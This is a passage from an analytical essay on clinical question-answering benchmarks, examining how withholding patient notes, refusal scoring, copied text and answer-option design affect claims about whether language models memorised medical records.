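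Wei and colleagues also gave the models the wrong research article, which is equivalent to swapping in another patient's notes. On the questions about facts and main conclusions, their four models left 82% to 100% of the answers blank with the wrong article. On the reasoning questions, DeepSeek scored 0.734 with the right article, 0.538 with none and 0.264 with the wrong one. The right article therefore raised its score by 20 points over no article, but by 47 points over the wrong one.

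A low score with another patient's notes doesn't show that the questions are hard to guess, because the wrong text can mislead a model or lead it to withhold an answer. Swapping the notes is more useful for checking whether a model uses the notes at all. GPT-5-mini scored 0.454 on the reasoning questions with the wrong article, only about five points less than with the right one.

The most direct test might be to have a few clinicians who have never seen the patients answer the multiple-choice questions without the records, since their score could not come from memory of the notes. If they chose the right option 55% of the time, setting c = 0.55 in the formula for QwQ would give 0.09. QwQ would then have memorised the answers to at most 9% of the questions, if it could guess as well as the clinicians.

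### Options that give less away

Researchers can also write questions and options that make the right answer harder to guess. For EHRNote-ChatQA, Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro list plausible ways of getting each question wrong before it wrote the options. Medical experts had helped to define six types of wrong answer. Some are misreadings of the patient's notes, and others are absent from the notes but believable for a patient of that kind. Kim and colleagues then shuffled the options so that the right answer is about equally often in each of the five positions, which means that a model that always picks the first option gets about 20%.

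They also asked for some wrong options that mention the same drugs, diseases or procedures as the right one but get the details wrong. This prevents a model with the notes from simply choosing the option whose words appear in them. But it can give a model without the notes a new clue. The first question in a conversation printed in the paper asks for a patient's main diagnosis and its underlying causes. All five options mention a bleed in the same part of the brain, four mention Moyamoya (a rare narrowing of the brain's arteries), and two mention a pair of small aneurysms. The right option combines all three, and so does one wrong option. A model that looked only for the elements that recur most often would narrow the five options to two without knowing anything about the patient.

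The questions in a conversation also build on one another, which is realistic but gives away facts. In this example, one question is whether there were complications during a hospital stay, and the next content question is which organisms caused "the infections". From then on, a model without notes can use the fact that the patient had infections, even if it chose an option about a stroke or depression in the previous turn.

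Expert reviewers changed 0.5% of the wrong options for the content questions in EHRNote-ChatQA, compared with about a quarter in EHRNoteQA. These rates don't show how much better the options were, because the reviewers used different criteria. Kim and colleagues told their reviewers to change a wrong option if it was actually correct, while the reviewers of EHRNoteQA also replaced options that were too easy to dismiss.

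Length is another possible clue, because a complete and accurate answer tends to take more words than a wrong one. In the printed conversation, however, the right option is never the longest of the five, and it is the shortest in five of the nine content questions, where chance would predict about two. Nine questions are too few to establish a pattern, but a simple program that always chooses the shortest option could test for one across all 8,036.

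## Refusals, grading rules and the claim that smaller models memorise more

AlMannaa and colleagues also conclude that smaller models memorise more than larger ones. They base this on answers the models wrote themselves, on which a model with 7 billion weights scored higher without notes than one with 32 billion. But their grading gives a refusal no more credit than a wrong answer, so the smaller model could have scored higher just by guessing more often.

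### The evidence for an effect of size

The comparison is between Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B, the two general models in the study. AlMannaa and colleagues tested the difference on the two open-ended question sets with three measures: the LLM judge's correctness mark, the estimate of logical implication, and BERTScore. The 7B model was significantly better in five of these six comparisons. The exception was BERTScore on EHR-DS-QA, where the two were level. The judge's scores for the 7B and 32B models were 9.7 and 0.7 on EHRNoteQA, and 24.8 and 20.2 on EHR-DS-QA. (The averages printed with the significance tests differ somewhat from these main results; for EHRNoteQA they are 7.0 and 1.3.)

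The gap is much wider on the two extractive sets, which the significance tests did not cover. On RadQA, a set of questions about radiology reports, the judge gave the 7B model 39.08 out of 100 and the 32B model 3.86.

| Model, no notes | RadQA: judge's score | RadQA: BERTScore | CliniQG4QA: judge's score | CliniQG4QA: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.08 | 70.73 | 27.02 | 74.06 |
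| HuatuoGPT-o1, 7 billion | 25.06 | 63.78 | 15.96 | 64.44 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 3.86 | 10.35 | 0.11 | 2.16 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 1.51 | 15.29 | 0.93 | 14.77 |

A score of 39 without the report is high, but a model could get it without remembering the report. Doctors often order a scan to check for an abnormality, and "no" is often the right answer.

On EHR-DS-QA, the 7B model also leads when the notes are provided. The judge scored it 5.3 points ahead with all notes and 4.6 points ahead without notes. Memory of the notes can hardly explain a lead when both models have them in the prompt. At least on that set, the difference may have more to do with how the two models write their answers and how the judge marks them.

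### What the judge rewards

The judge gives a refusal the lowest mark for correctness, 1, the same as an answer with no correct claims. An answer gets 2 if at least one of its claims is correct, 3 if about half are and 4 if most are. Additions don't lower the mark unless they contradict the reference. In the rubric's example, an answer still gets 5 after adding "on Tuesday" to the reference's statement that a patient went to hospital.

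Suppose the reference answer for the invented woman is "apixaban". A model that replies "apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, with a check-up in two weeks" gets full marks even if it made up the dose and the check-up. "Warfarin" and "The record is empty, so I can't tell" both get 1, the lowest mark, which becomes zero on the rescaled range. A refusal therefore never scores higher than a guess, and a long guess has several chances to include something correct. Giving refusals the lowest mark is reasonable when the model has the notes, since a refusal is then a failure, but without notes a refusal is usually the best reply.

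A model's score S depends on how often it answers as well as on how good its answers are:

S = a × q + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of questions that the model attempts, q is its average score on those questions, and r is the credit for abstaining. Under this rubric r is zero, so S = a × q. Suppose one model attempts 95 of 100 questions with an average score of 0.25, and another attempts only 10 with an average of 0.40. The first gets 0.24 overall and the second 0.04, although the second model's answers are better on average. AlMannaa and colleagues do not report how often each model refused, which one would need to know to tell the two cases apart.

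Even a and q together would not quite show which model has memorised more. A model that attempts only the easy questions will have a high q even if it has memorised no more than the other. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models attempted.

### Signs that the larger models declined

The BERTScores in the table are indirect evidence of refusals. Even a wrong answer usually scores near 70 if it is in ordinary medical language, while the standard BERTScore software gives an empty reply zero. The 32B model averaged 10.35 on RadQA and 2.16 on CliniQG4QA, which suggests that most of its replies were empty or nearly so. If every reply was either empty or an ordinary sentence scoring about 70, the model wrote a sentence for about 15% of the RadQA questions and 3% of the CliniQG4QA questions. These percentages are inferred from averages, not counted, but a model that usually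 answered would be unlikely to score so low.

The prompt sets out a separate field for the answer, which a model may leave blank when the record is missing. But that can't be the only cause of blanks, because the 32B model's BERTScores barely changed, at 10.02 and 2.17, when the prompt contained the patient's other notes. Some blanks may have been technical failures, for example if the model wrote its reply outside the field and the software found nothing to extract. In either case, a blank doesn't show what the model remembers.

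On the open-ended questions, the 32B model did write sentences. Its BERTScore on EHRNoteQA was 67, but its score from the judge was only 0.7. Since one correct claim is worth 25 points, at most 3% of its answers can have contained one. When given options, the same model picked the right one for 58% of these questions, so real guesses should have been right more than 3% of the time. It probably wrote that the record contained no such information. On EHR-DS-QA it scored 20.2, so it must have attempted at least a fifth of the questions, and the 7B model's lead over it is smaller there than on the other three sets.

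The multiple-choice version of EHRNoteQA is a useful check because the prompt calls for a letter, which leaves models less room to decline. Without notes, the two larger models scored seven or eight points higher on this version than the two smaller ones. If the smaller models had memorised more of the notes, we would expect them to have scored higher. In direct tests on other language models, word-for-word memorisation also increases with model size.

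### Whether larger models refuse more often

This explanation would be more convincing if larger models generally refused more often, but the evidence on that is mixed. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which covers robots answering questions about their surroundings, reports that abstention improved with size within two families of Qwen vision models but not across families. By contrast, *HalluLens* (2025) reports that larger models in a family tend to refuse factual questions less often.

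Two broader studies found that model size had little effect on how often models abstained. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 sets of questions, some made unanswerable by deleting the context. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion weights in the Llama family made almost no difference to how often the models abstained when they should. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked 27 models about features added to the game Minecraft after the cut-off date of the documents supplied. Larger models were more accurate on answerable questions, but size was not significantly associated with how often models admitted that the information was missing.

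AlMannaa and colleagues' result, though, depends on two particular models. Qwen2.5 32B was the best model overall at abstaining in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests. Qwen2.5 7B seems to guess freely, since *HalluLens* gives it a hallucination rate of 85%, compared with 48% for a Llama model of similar size. A cautious 32B model and a 7B model that guesses would produce the published scores even if neither had memorised a note. Still, caution on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell almost to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

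A more direct illustration comes from Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, who used three sizes of Qwen2.5 and counted correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. They asked which disease a drug treats or should not be used for. The models saw a page about the drug, five diseases, and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". For 160 of the questions, the page mentioned neither the right disease nor the broader family it belongs to, with these results:

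| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Correct when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 28.7 | 50.6 | 20.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.8 | 2.5 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.9 | 2.5 | 85.6 | 82.6 |

The smallest model gave twice as many correct answers as the other two because it attempted far more questions. It answered four in five and was usually wrong, while the larger models answered about one in six and were usually right. The first column alone therefore doesn't show that the smallest model remembered the most medicine.

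The 7B and 14B models behaved almost identically, so refusals did not rise steadily with size. Rayeed and colleagues did not test the 32B model. Their results also show that the 7B model can decline to answer when the prompt offers that option. The 7B model probably wrote real answers to AlMannaa and colleagues' extractive questions partly because their prompt did not offer that option.

### When "insufficient information" is the right answer

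Some benchmarks give credit for refusing to answer, so withholding the notes can raise a model's score. For *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) sampled 400 MIMIC-IV patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease or coronary artery disease. A language model turned each patient's dates, laboratory values, diagnosis codes and drugs into a long dialogue between patient and clinician, covering several visits. Of these dialogues, 385 passed automatic checks. Because the dialogues are new, the models are unlikely to have seen them in training, although they could have seen the underlying hospital data.

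The benchmark has 6,271 questions in nine tasks, such as finding a laboratory value for a given date, describing a trend across visits or comparing two patients. Wang and colleagues tested four models with eight versions of the history, including an empty one, the last visit only, a summary, passages found by a search, and the full dialogue. They checked 370 of the questions by hand and agreed with the reference answer for 98.9%.

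For 1,500 of the questions, the right answer is "insufficient information", because the dialogue leaves out the value or drug needed to answer. A program that always gave this reply would get all 1,500 right. The missing fact is in the patient's MIMIC data, so a model that correctly recalled it from training and gave it as the answer would be marked wrong.

In the formula, r is 1 for these questions and 0 for the others. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.332 without any dialogue, which is about 2,082 correct answers. It abstained on 68.5% of the 1,500 questions, which accounts for about 1,028 of those correct answers. That leaves 1,054 correct answers to the other 4,771 questions, a score of 0.22. The last column below shows the result of this calculation for all four models.

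| Model | All questions: no dialogue / full dialogue | Abstained when it should: no dialogue / full dialogue | Without the 1,500 questions: no dialogue / full dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.236 / 0.672 | 0.355 / 0.701 | 0.20 / 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.332 / 0.630 | 0.685 / 0.698 | 0.22 / 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.079 / 0.706 | 0.000 / 0.907 | 0.10 / 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.203 / 0.698 | 0.204 / 0.747 | 0.20 / 0.68 |

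(Adding up the published scores for the separate tasks gives results that differ by up to 0.05 from the last column but rank the models in the same order.)

GPT-4o-mini's lead without context came mainly from declining to answer, since most of it disappears when the 1,500 unanswerable questions are left out. Wang and colleagues call the model an outlier and suggest instead that its high score reflects hallucination. With the full dialogue, Haiku scores slightly higher than Sonnet across all questions but lower on the answerable ones.

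The remaining 0.20 or so is not evidence of memory either. A model that always says "no" gets half of the benchmark's 600 yes/no questions right, because the answers are evenly split. On the 1,500 questions about laboratory values, no model got more than 0.6% right without the dialogue. Always guessing a typical value, such as 4.0 for potassium, should do better than that. The models probably declined most of these questions too, but here a refusal received no credit.

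### Refusals that the scoring program missed

Haiku's score of 0.079 without the dialogue is probably too low. Wang and colleagues extracted the answer from each reply with a program that often failed when a Claude model refused in a long sentence. This happened most often for Haiku without the dialogue. On 400 treatment questions with four options, Haiku got 1.2% right, where random guessing would get 25%, so it must rarely have picked an option. It also scored zero on questions about trends, on comparisons between patients, and on the 1,500 questions where it should have abstained.

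By the paper's definition, Haiku therefore "over-answered" all 1,500 questions. But a reply such as "I don't see a dialogue in your message. Could you share it?" is a valid refusal, and a program that searches for "insufficient information" could still mark it wrong. If Haiku had declined all 1,500 questions and the program had recognised every refusal, Haiku's score would have been 0.32, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's, and adding the dialogue would have raised it by about 39 points instead of 63. Wang and colleagues take the larger figure as a sign that Haiku makes the cleanest use of the context.

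The true score may be well below 0.32. Wang and colleagues also rescored the 1,500 questions with a more lenient program that accepted phrases such as "not measured" as abstentions. Without the dialogue, the four models' combined abstention rate rose only from 31.1% to 35.3%, an increase of about 250 replies. Even if all of these were Haiku's, its total would be only 0.12. The lenient program may still have missed replies that pointed out the missing dialogue. Anyone could settle this by reading a sample of the models' predictions, all of which Wang and colleagues have released.

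Some replies are hard to classify even for a human reader. When one model in the study by Thakur and colleagues was asked how much protection copper horse armor gives in Minecraft, it replied that no such item exists. The clinical equivalent would be a model saying that the woman did not go home on a blood thinner when her record is missing. Thakur and colleagues do not count such denials as abstentions, because the model has no grounds for them. When they reran the analysis with denials counted as abstentions, their findings about retrieval held, but those about release dates and step-by-step reasoning changed.

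### Abstention and the amount of text

Refusals also depend on how much text the model receives, but they don't rise steadily with it. On Wang and colleagues' 1,500 questions, the four models abstained 31% of the time on average with no dialogue, 92% with only the last visit and 76% with the full dialogue. Every model abstained more often with only the last visit than with the full dialogue. Under the lenient scoring, the averages were 93% with the last visit and 84% with the full dialogue, so missed refusals explain only part of the difference.

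Other studies have also found that models abstain more when they have some text, even if it doesn't help. In *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) told models to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure. On ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o gave that reply 40% of the time with no passage and 100% of the time with an unrelated one. Thakur and colleagues compared models with and without retrieved passages that could not contain the answer. The passages significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 cases. Models may therefore guess more often when given no notes than when given the wrong notes.

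The type of question can reverse this. On yes/no questions from biomedical experts, GPT-4o abstained 46% of the time without a passage and never when given an unrelated one. Wen and colleagues found that unrelated text pushed models towards answering "no" to these questions.

The drop from the last visit to the full dialogue probably has a different cause. A full dialogue contains many dates and values that resemble the missing one, and a model can mistake one of them for the answer or guess a plausible number from them. Wang and colleagues examined 307 replies to the full dialogue that the strict program had not counted as abstentions. About a third were refusals the program had missed. About 54% of the rest gave a specific value that the dialogue did not support.

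Rayeed and colleagues tested the effect of such partial information by editing pages that originally named the right disease. In one version they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease, and in the other they replaced its name with that of the broader disease family. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters declined to answer 17 percentage points less often when the family name was present, and gave wrong answers 5 points more often. Instructing the models to decline when the page names only a broad category did not solve the problem, because they then declined more often on every kind of page, including those that contained the answer.

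Clinical notes are full of such partial information. If the woman's discharge summary is missing but a later scan report says "on anticoagulation", a model may be more likely to answer "apixaban" than if none of its notes mentioned her treatment.

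## Withholding only the relevant notes

When researchers remove only the notes marked as containing the answer, the model still has the rest of the record to read, as it would in a hospital where one document was missing. If the model scores higher with only the other notes than with no notes, those notes helped, but not necessarily by supplying evidence.

### One model under four conditions

On the open-ended EHRNoteQA questions, the LLM judge used by AlMannaa and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 32B 0.71 out of 100 with no notes, 25.59 with other notes only, 67.88 with all notes and 76.01 with relevant notes only. The four differences are therefore:

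Context lift = 67.88 − 0.71 = 67.17

Value of the remaining record = 25.59 − 0.71 = 24.88

Contribution of the relevant notes = 67.88 − 25.59 = 42.29

Cost of distraction = 76.01 − 67.88 = 8.13

By this count, the other notes account for more than a third of the context lift, even though the relevant notes alone raise the score by 75.30 points, which is more than the whole lift. When the relevant notes are missing, the other notes raise the score by 25 points. When the relevant notes are present, adding the others lowers it by 8 points, so the model doesn't need them once it has the relevant ones.

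AlMannaa and colleagues take the 8-point drop with all notes as a sign that models struggle to pick out the relevant information in a full record. The drop grows to 11.6 points for records of more than 8,000 tokens, which fits this explanation. On EHR-DS-QA, all four models also scored 2 to 4 points higher with only the relevant note. However, HuatuoGPT-o1 scored about 2 points higher on the open-ended EHRNoteQA questions with all notes than with only the relevant ones. When Qwen2.5 32B had answer options to choose from, it got 91.0% right with all notes and 90.3% with only the relevant ones, so it could evidently still find the facts it needed to choose an option. The extra notes may instead have changed which facts it put into a one-sentence answer.

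Searching the record first sometimes prevented the drop in score that came from giving the model all the notes. On the long EHRNoteQA records, Qwen2.5 32B scored 62.5 with all notes, 74.2 with the relevant notes, and 73.5 with the fifteen passages that best matched the question. With only five passages it scored 60.4, so the benefit depended on how much text the search returned.

### Where the other notes helped

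The table gives each model's score with no notes, followed by its score with other notes only. The multiple-choice figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, and the rest are the judge's scores.

| Model | EHRNoteQA, open-ended | EHRNoteQA, multiple choice | EHR-DS-QA | RadQA | CliniQG4QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 9.7 / 25.2 | 51.5 / 59.9 | 24.8 / 29.9 | 39.1 / 38.9 | 27.0 / 27.0 |
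| HuatuoGPT-o1, 7 billion | 7.9 / 26.6 | 51.1 / 58.4 | 26.7 / 28.5 | 25.1 / 24.4 | 16.0 / 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.7 / 25.6 | 58.3 / 58.7 | 20.2 / 22.2 | 3.9 / 3.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 2.7 / 27.5 | 59.2 / 60.2 | 24.2 / 27.2 | 1.5 / 1.1 | 0.9 / 1.0 |

On RadQA and CliniQG4QA, the other notes added almost nothing. AlMannaa and colleagues explain that the answer to each question is in a single report or note, so the rest of the record is uninformative. The two smaller models' results fit this explanation. The two larger models seem to have left most answers blank in both conditions, so their scores neither support nor contradict it. The records in CliniQG4QA are also short, so there may have been little left to read.

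AlMannaa and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 32B's gain on the two open-ended sets and found it significant in five of six comparisons. On EHRNoteQA, none of the 5,000 random draws reversed the gain on any of the three measures. On EHR-DS-QA, it was significant for the judge's correctness score (p = 0.015) and BERTScore (p = 0.03), but not for logical implication (p = 0.18). The EHRNoteQA gain is 18 points in the averages printed with the test, instead of 25. Either figure is much too large to be due to chance in which questions the set includes.

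The other notes added only 2 to 5 points on EHR-DS-QA, although its records are about five times as long as those in EHRNoteQA. The gain may therefore not depend mainly on how much evidence is left. The models already attempted many of the EHR-DS-QA questions without notes, so they had less room to improve simply by answering more often.

### Four explanations for the 25 points

AlMannaa and colleagues conclude that the rest of the record is informative, and for some questions it must be. The remaining notes in EHRNoteQA are mostly radiology reports. Kweon and colleagues give an example question about the abnormalities on a patient's CT scans, which the CT report should answer at least as well as the summary. They class 14% of their questions as about test results, which can also include laboratory tests.

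The model may also have read a copy of the missing text. Doctors often paste a radiologist's conclusions into the discharge summary, so a researcher who removes the summary still leaves the original wording in the radiology report.

Or the other notes may have improved the model's guesses. An X-ray report of a broken hip doesn't mention the operation that followed, but a model can infer that the patient probably had one and went home with a blood thinner. It would give the same answer for anyone with a similar X-ray. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that incomplete text often helps in this way. They used a language model to judge whether the passages supplied with a general-knowledge question were enough to answer it. When the passages were not enough, the best models they tested still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Many correct answers remained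 after they excluded the questions a model could answer without any passages.

Finally, the model may simply have attempted more questions once the prompt included a record. Suppose that Qwen2.5 32B gets one claim right in each answer it attempts, which earns 25 points. It would then score about 0.7 if it attempted 3% of the questions and 25 if it attempted all of them. These are almost exactly the two published scores, so answering more often could explain the whole gain, even if the answers themselves were no better.

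The multiple-choice results support this explanation for the larger models. If the other notes had supplied the answers to a quarter of the questions, regardless of whether the model could have guessed them, they should have corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers. Qwen2.5 32B got 42% of the questions wrong without notes, so its accuracy should have risen by about 10 points. It rose by 0.4 points, or about four questions. The other notes might have corrected some answers and spoiled others, but more likely they added little to what the model could already guess from the options. The two smaller models gained 7 and 8 points, so they probably did get some information from the notes.

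Some evidence also goes against this explanation. In the tests by Wen and colleagues and in ClinTraceBench's last-visit condition, models usually declined more often with unhelpful text than with none. But those models often guessed when they had no text, whereas Qwen2.5 32B seems to have declined nearly every open-ended EHRNoteQA question when it had no notes, so it had little room to decline more often.

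### Text copied from note to note

Copying is so common in hospital records that removing one note often leaves much of its text in the record. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from one American health system. It counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. It found that 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author. Progress notes, which clinicians must update at least daily, contained more duplicated text than notes about single events such as operations.

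*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) used the software's log to trace where each character of a note came from. The copied share of intensive-care residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 notes and found at least one error in 86% of them. Some errors were statements that had been true when first written but were no longer true when copied. A model that reads such a statement may give an outdated answer, so when only the relevant notes are withheld, copied text in the other notes can lower the model's score as well as raise it.

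MIMIC has the same problem, though its extent varies widely by note type. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) puts the redundancy of MIMIC's resident admission notes at 97% to 98% and that of one type of nursing report at 0.12%. *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (2023) found that 5% of MIMIC-III notes repeated a sentence within the note, and that 53% had a duplicate when repeats between notes were also counted. Many of these repeats are probably stock phrases that reveal nothing about a patient.

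EHRNoteQA has no progress notes, which limits the problem. In EHR-DS-QA, a patient's other discharge summaries can stay in the prompt, and doctors may well have copied text from one to the next. The small gain on EHR-DS-QA suggests that few answers remained in the prompt this way, perhaps because many of the questions are about one particular hospital stay.

### A control that would separate the explanations

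A researcher could separate these explanations with two controls, each replacing the remaining notes with another patient's notes of the same type and length. For the invented woman with atrial fibrillation, the first control would replace the two scan reports and the ulcer summary with the same kinds of document from a randomly chosen patient. The second would use documents from another woman in her seventies with atrial fibrillation and a recent pneumonia.

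If Qwen2.5 32B still scored about 25 with the random patient's notes, the presence of any record would be enough to make it guess. If it scored about 25 with the similar patient's notes but not the random patient's, it would be guessing from the kind of patient. If it reached that score only with the woman's own notes, they would contain evidence about her in particular. The researcher could then delete the sentences that state the answer and rerun the test to see whether the model had copied the answer or inferred it.

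The researcher should also count refusals in each condition and repeat the test with an instruction to give a best guess. AlMannaa and colleagues ran none of these controls. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) shows how to keep the amount of text constant. Every prompt has five passages, and when some of the passages containing the answer are removed, they are replaced with passages on the same topic that lack it.

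### Removing the record in stages

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, remove most of a patient's record but always keep a few basic facts. They used 154,834 visits to the emergency department in MIMIC-IV that ended in admission to hospital. The model receives what staff had recorded by the time of admission, including vital signs, scan reports, any laboratory results and the patient's history, and it lists the diagnoses. An LLM judge counts how many of them match the diagnoses on record for the emergency visit. With m matches,

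precision P = m / (number of diagnoses the model listed)

recall R = m / (number of diagnoses on record)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The main score uses only "supported" diagnoses, for which another language model found direct evidence in the input. These make up about a third of the total.

Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on some of the patients and tested it on others. When they cut the full input down to the patient's demographic details and chief complaint (the brief reason for the visit), F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.34, precision from 0.48 to 0.35, and recall from 0.54 to 0.33. If the model had only become more cautious, it would have listed fewer diagnoses but got a larger share of them right, so precision should not have fallen.

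Two simple baselines score well below the model's 0.34. Always listing the three most common diagnoses in the training data gives an F1 of 0.05, and copying the diagnoses of the most similar training case gives 0.13. The model's remaining score therefore can't come just from knowing what is common at this hospital. It comes largely from the chief complaint, which sometimes names the diagnosis. In the example record that Li and colleagues print, the chief complaint is "SAH, Transfer". SAH stands for subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, which is also the recorded diagnosis.

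The drop of 0.17 may overstate how much the rest of the record contributes, because the model was trained on full records. It would probably have scored higher than 0.34 if Li and colleagues had trained it on the short version.

The researchers also removed one kind of input at a time for 2,000 visits. Without radiology reports, F1 fell by 0.37 for fractures and by 0.22 for pneumonia. Without laboratory results, it fell by 0.16 for acute kidney injury, which doctors diagnose mainly from a blood test. The score for atrial fibrillation fell only when heart tracings (ECGs) were removed. The losses occurred where a doctor would expect them. This is better evidence that the model used the record than a fall in the average score would be, because a general willingness to answer would not produce this pattern.

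Even with the full input, a model may only be copying a diagnosis that someone else already made. Li and colleagues checked whether each supported diagnosis, or every main word in it, appeared in the input. It did for 43% of them, and the model had to infer the other 57%. The true share of stated diagnoses is probably higher, because the check missed abbreviations and paraphrases.

| System | Stated diagnoses found (%) | Unstated diagnoses found (%) |
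|---|---|---|
| Models without training on the task | 37–65 | 3–31 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | 74 | 56 |
| Copying the most similar case | 22 | 8 |
| Clinician | 45 | 48 |

The clinician, who worked from the same text, did about equally well whether or not the diagnosis was in it. The models without special training did much worse when the diagnosis was not in the text. Li and colleagues argue that memory of the records should have helped with exactly these diagnoses. They also ran a probe for memorised text.

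### Answers that survive in the case description

An answer can survive in later notes, as "apixaban" does in the invented woman's head scan report and ulcer summary. One remedy is to remove everything written after the event. Li and colleagues cut the record at the time of admission, but a scan may take place before the cut-off and its report become available only afterwards. When they filtered by when each result became readable, 19% of the radiology reports dropped out and F1 fell by 0.034.

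The answer can also remain in a case description that someone wrote after the diagnosis was known. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four models different accounts of the same 1,053 emergency admissions and asked them to choose from 50 groups of diagnoses. The models were correct in 25.4% of cases when given information available at arrival, such as the triage record and past illnesses. Their accuracy was 39.7% with benchmark-style summaries that a language model had written from the hospital record, and 45.3% with the history section of the discharge summary.

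Zhu and colleagues then deleted the names of diagnoses from every version. All the scores fell by 3 to 5 points, but the gaps between them stayed the same. A summary that doesn't contain the words "gastrointestinal bleeding" may still contain "melena", the black stool that such bleeding causes. The patient could have reported some of these details on arrival, so not all of them are hindsight. MIMIC has no emergency doctor's notes from arrival to check this against, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. A researcher who withholds a discharge summary but keeps a case description based on it is still giving the model some of the summary's contents.

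### Searching what is left

The simplest way to look for a surviving answer is to search the remaining notes for its wording. In the woman's case, a search for "apixaban" finds "fall, on apixaban" in the scan report but would miss the brand name Eliquis. Matching runs of ten words, as Steinkamp and colleagues did, works well for finding pasted paragraphs but would miss this three-word phrase. A search for an answer like "no" or "120" finds a match in almost every record, usually in a sentence about something else.

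Joren and colleagues compared several methods of judging whether a text is enough to answer a question, using 115 difficult examples that people had labeled. Searching the text for the reference answer was right 81% of the time but missed about a quarter of the sufficient texts. A model that checks whether the text logically implies the answer was right 83% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given written instructions and one worked example, was right 93% of the time without needing the reference answer. These were general-knowledge questions, so the method would still need testing on clinical notes.

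A successful search doesn't prove that the text answers the question, either. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, a search found the answer in the partly degraded passages for all 1,000 questions, but an audit of 200 judged 4% of them insufficient to answer the question. A sensible check would therefore be to search for the answer and its synonyms first, then have a language model assess what remains and a clinician read a sample.

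The researcher can then report the score with only the other notes separately for questions whose answer still appears in those notes and for the rest. If the 25-point gain on EHRNoteQA came from evidence or copied text, nearly all of it should be in the first group. A similar gain in the second group would suggest better guesses or a greater willingness to answer.

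## Testing directly whether notes were memorised

AlMannaa and colleagues present the condition without notes as a test of whether a model has memorised them. A researcher can test this more directly by giving a model the beginning of a note and checking whether it writes the rest, or by comparing a model trained on the note with one that wasn't.

### Extractable and counterfactual memorisation

A passage is extractable if a model reproduces it when given the text that came before it in the training data. Researchers test for this with a continuation probe. They might give the model the first 50 tokens of a discharge summary, let it write the next few hundred, and look for long stretches that match the original exactly. Short matches don't count, because any model trained on medical text can write "in no acute distress" in the right place.

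Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that training on one particular document makes:

memorisation of x = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

The score can be the share of questions about the document that the models answer correctly. Suppose developers train ten models on a large body of hospital text that includes the invented woman's pneumonia summary, and ten more on the same text without it. Without any notes in the prompt, the models trained on the summary answer "apixaban" 70% of the time, and the others 65%. The summary is responsible for only 5 percentage points. The other 65 come from general knowledge and guessing, which both groups share. Training large models many times is too expensive, so researchers usually compare a model before and after further training on some text.

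The condition without notes measures neither kind of memorisation. The prompt contains none of the note's text, so the model has nothing to continue. There is also no comparison model known never to have seen the notes, so the test can't show how much of the score comes from guessing.

### Questions that don't identify the patient

Suppose the question is "What did the colonoscopy show?" MIMIC contains no names, and thousands of its patients have had a colonoscopy. Even a model that had memorised every note could not tell which patient the question was about. Its best reply would be the most common finding, which a model with no memory of the notes would also give.

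A rough calculation shows how little such a question helps to identify the note it is about. Identifying one of the 331,794 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV takes log₂ 331,794, or about 18.3 bits. If one summary in 20 reports a colonoscopy, a question that mentions one supplies log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and leaves some 16,600 candidates. A question about a rare combination of diseases supplies more, and the answer options may too if the right one repeats an unusual phrase from the note. But for ordinary questions, a low score without notes is weak evidence that a model has not memorised them.

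Dates could be a much better cue. A question writer may add a date to distinguish between a patient's hospital stays, and in MIMIC this would be a shifted date such as 14 March 2150. If the shifted dates were spread evenly over a century, only about nine discharge summaries would share each date, and the mention of a colonoscopy would usually narrow these to one.

This works only if the training data contained the date together with the note. MIMIC-III notes include shifted dates in their text. In MIMIC-IV, the source of EHRNoteQA, the text has underscores in place of dates, and the shifted dates are in a separate column, so a developer would have had to combine the two before training. Dates in EHRNoteQA questions are therefore probably a weak cue.

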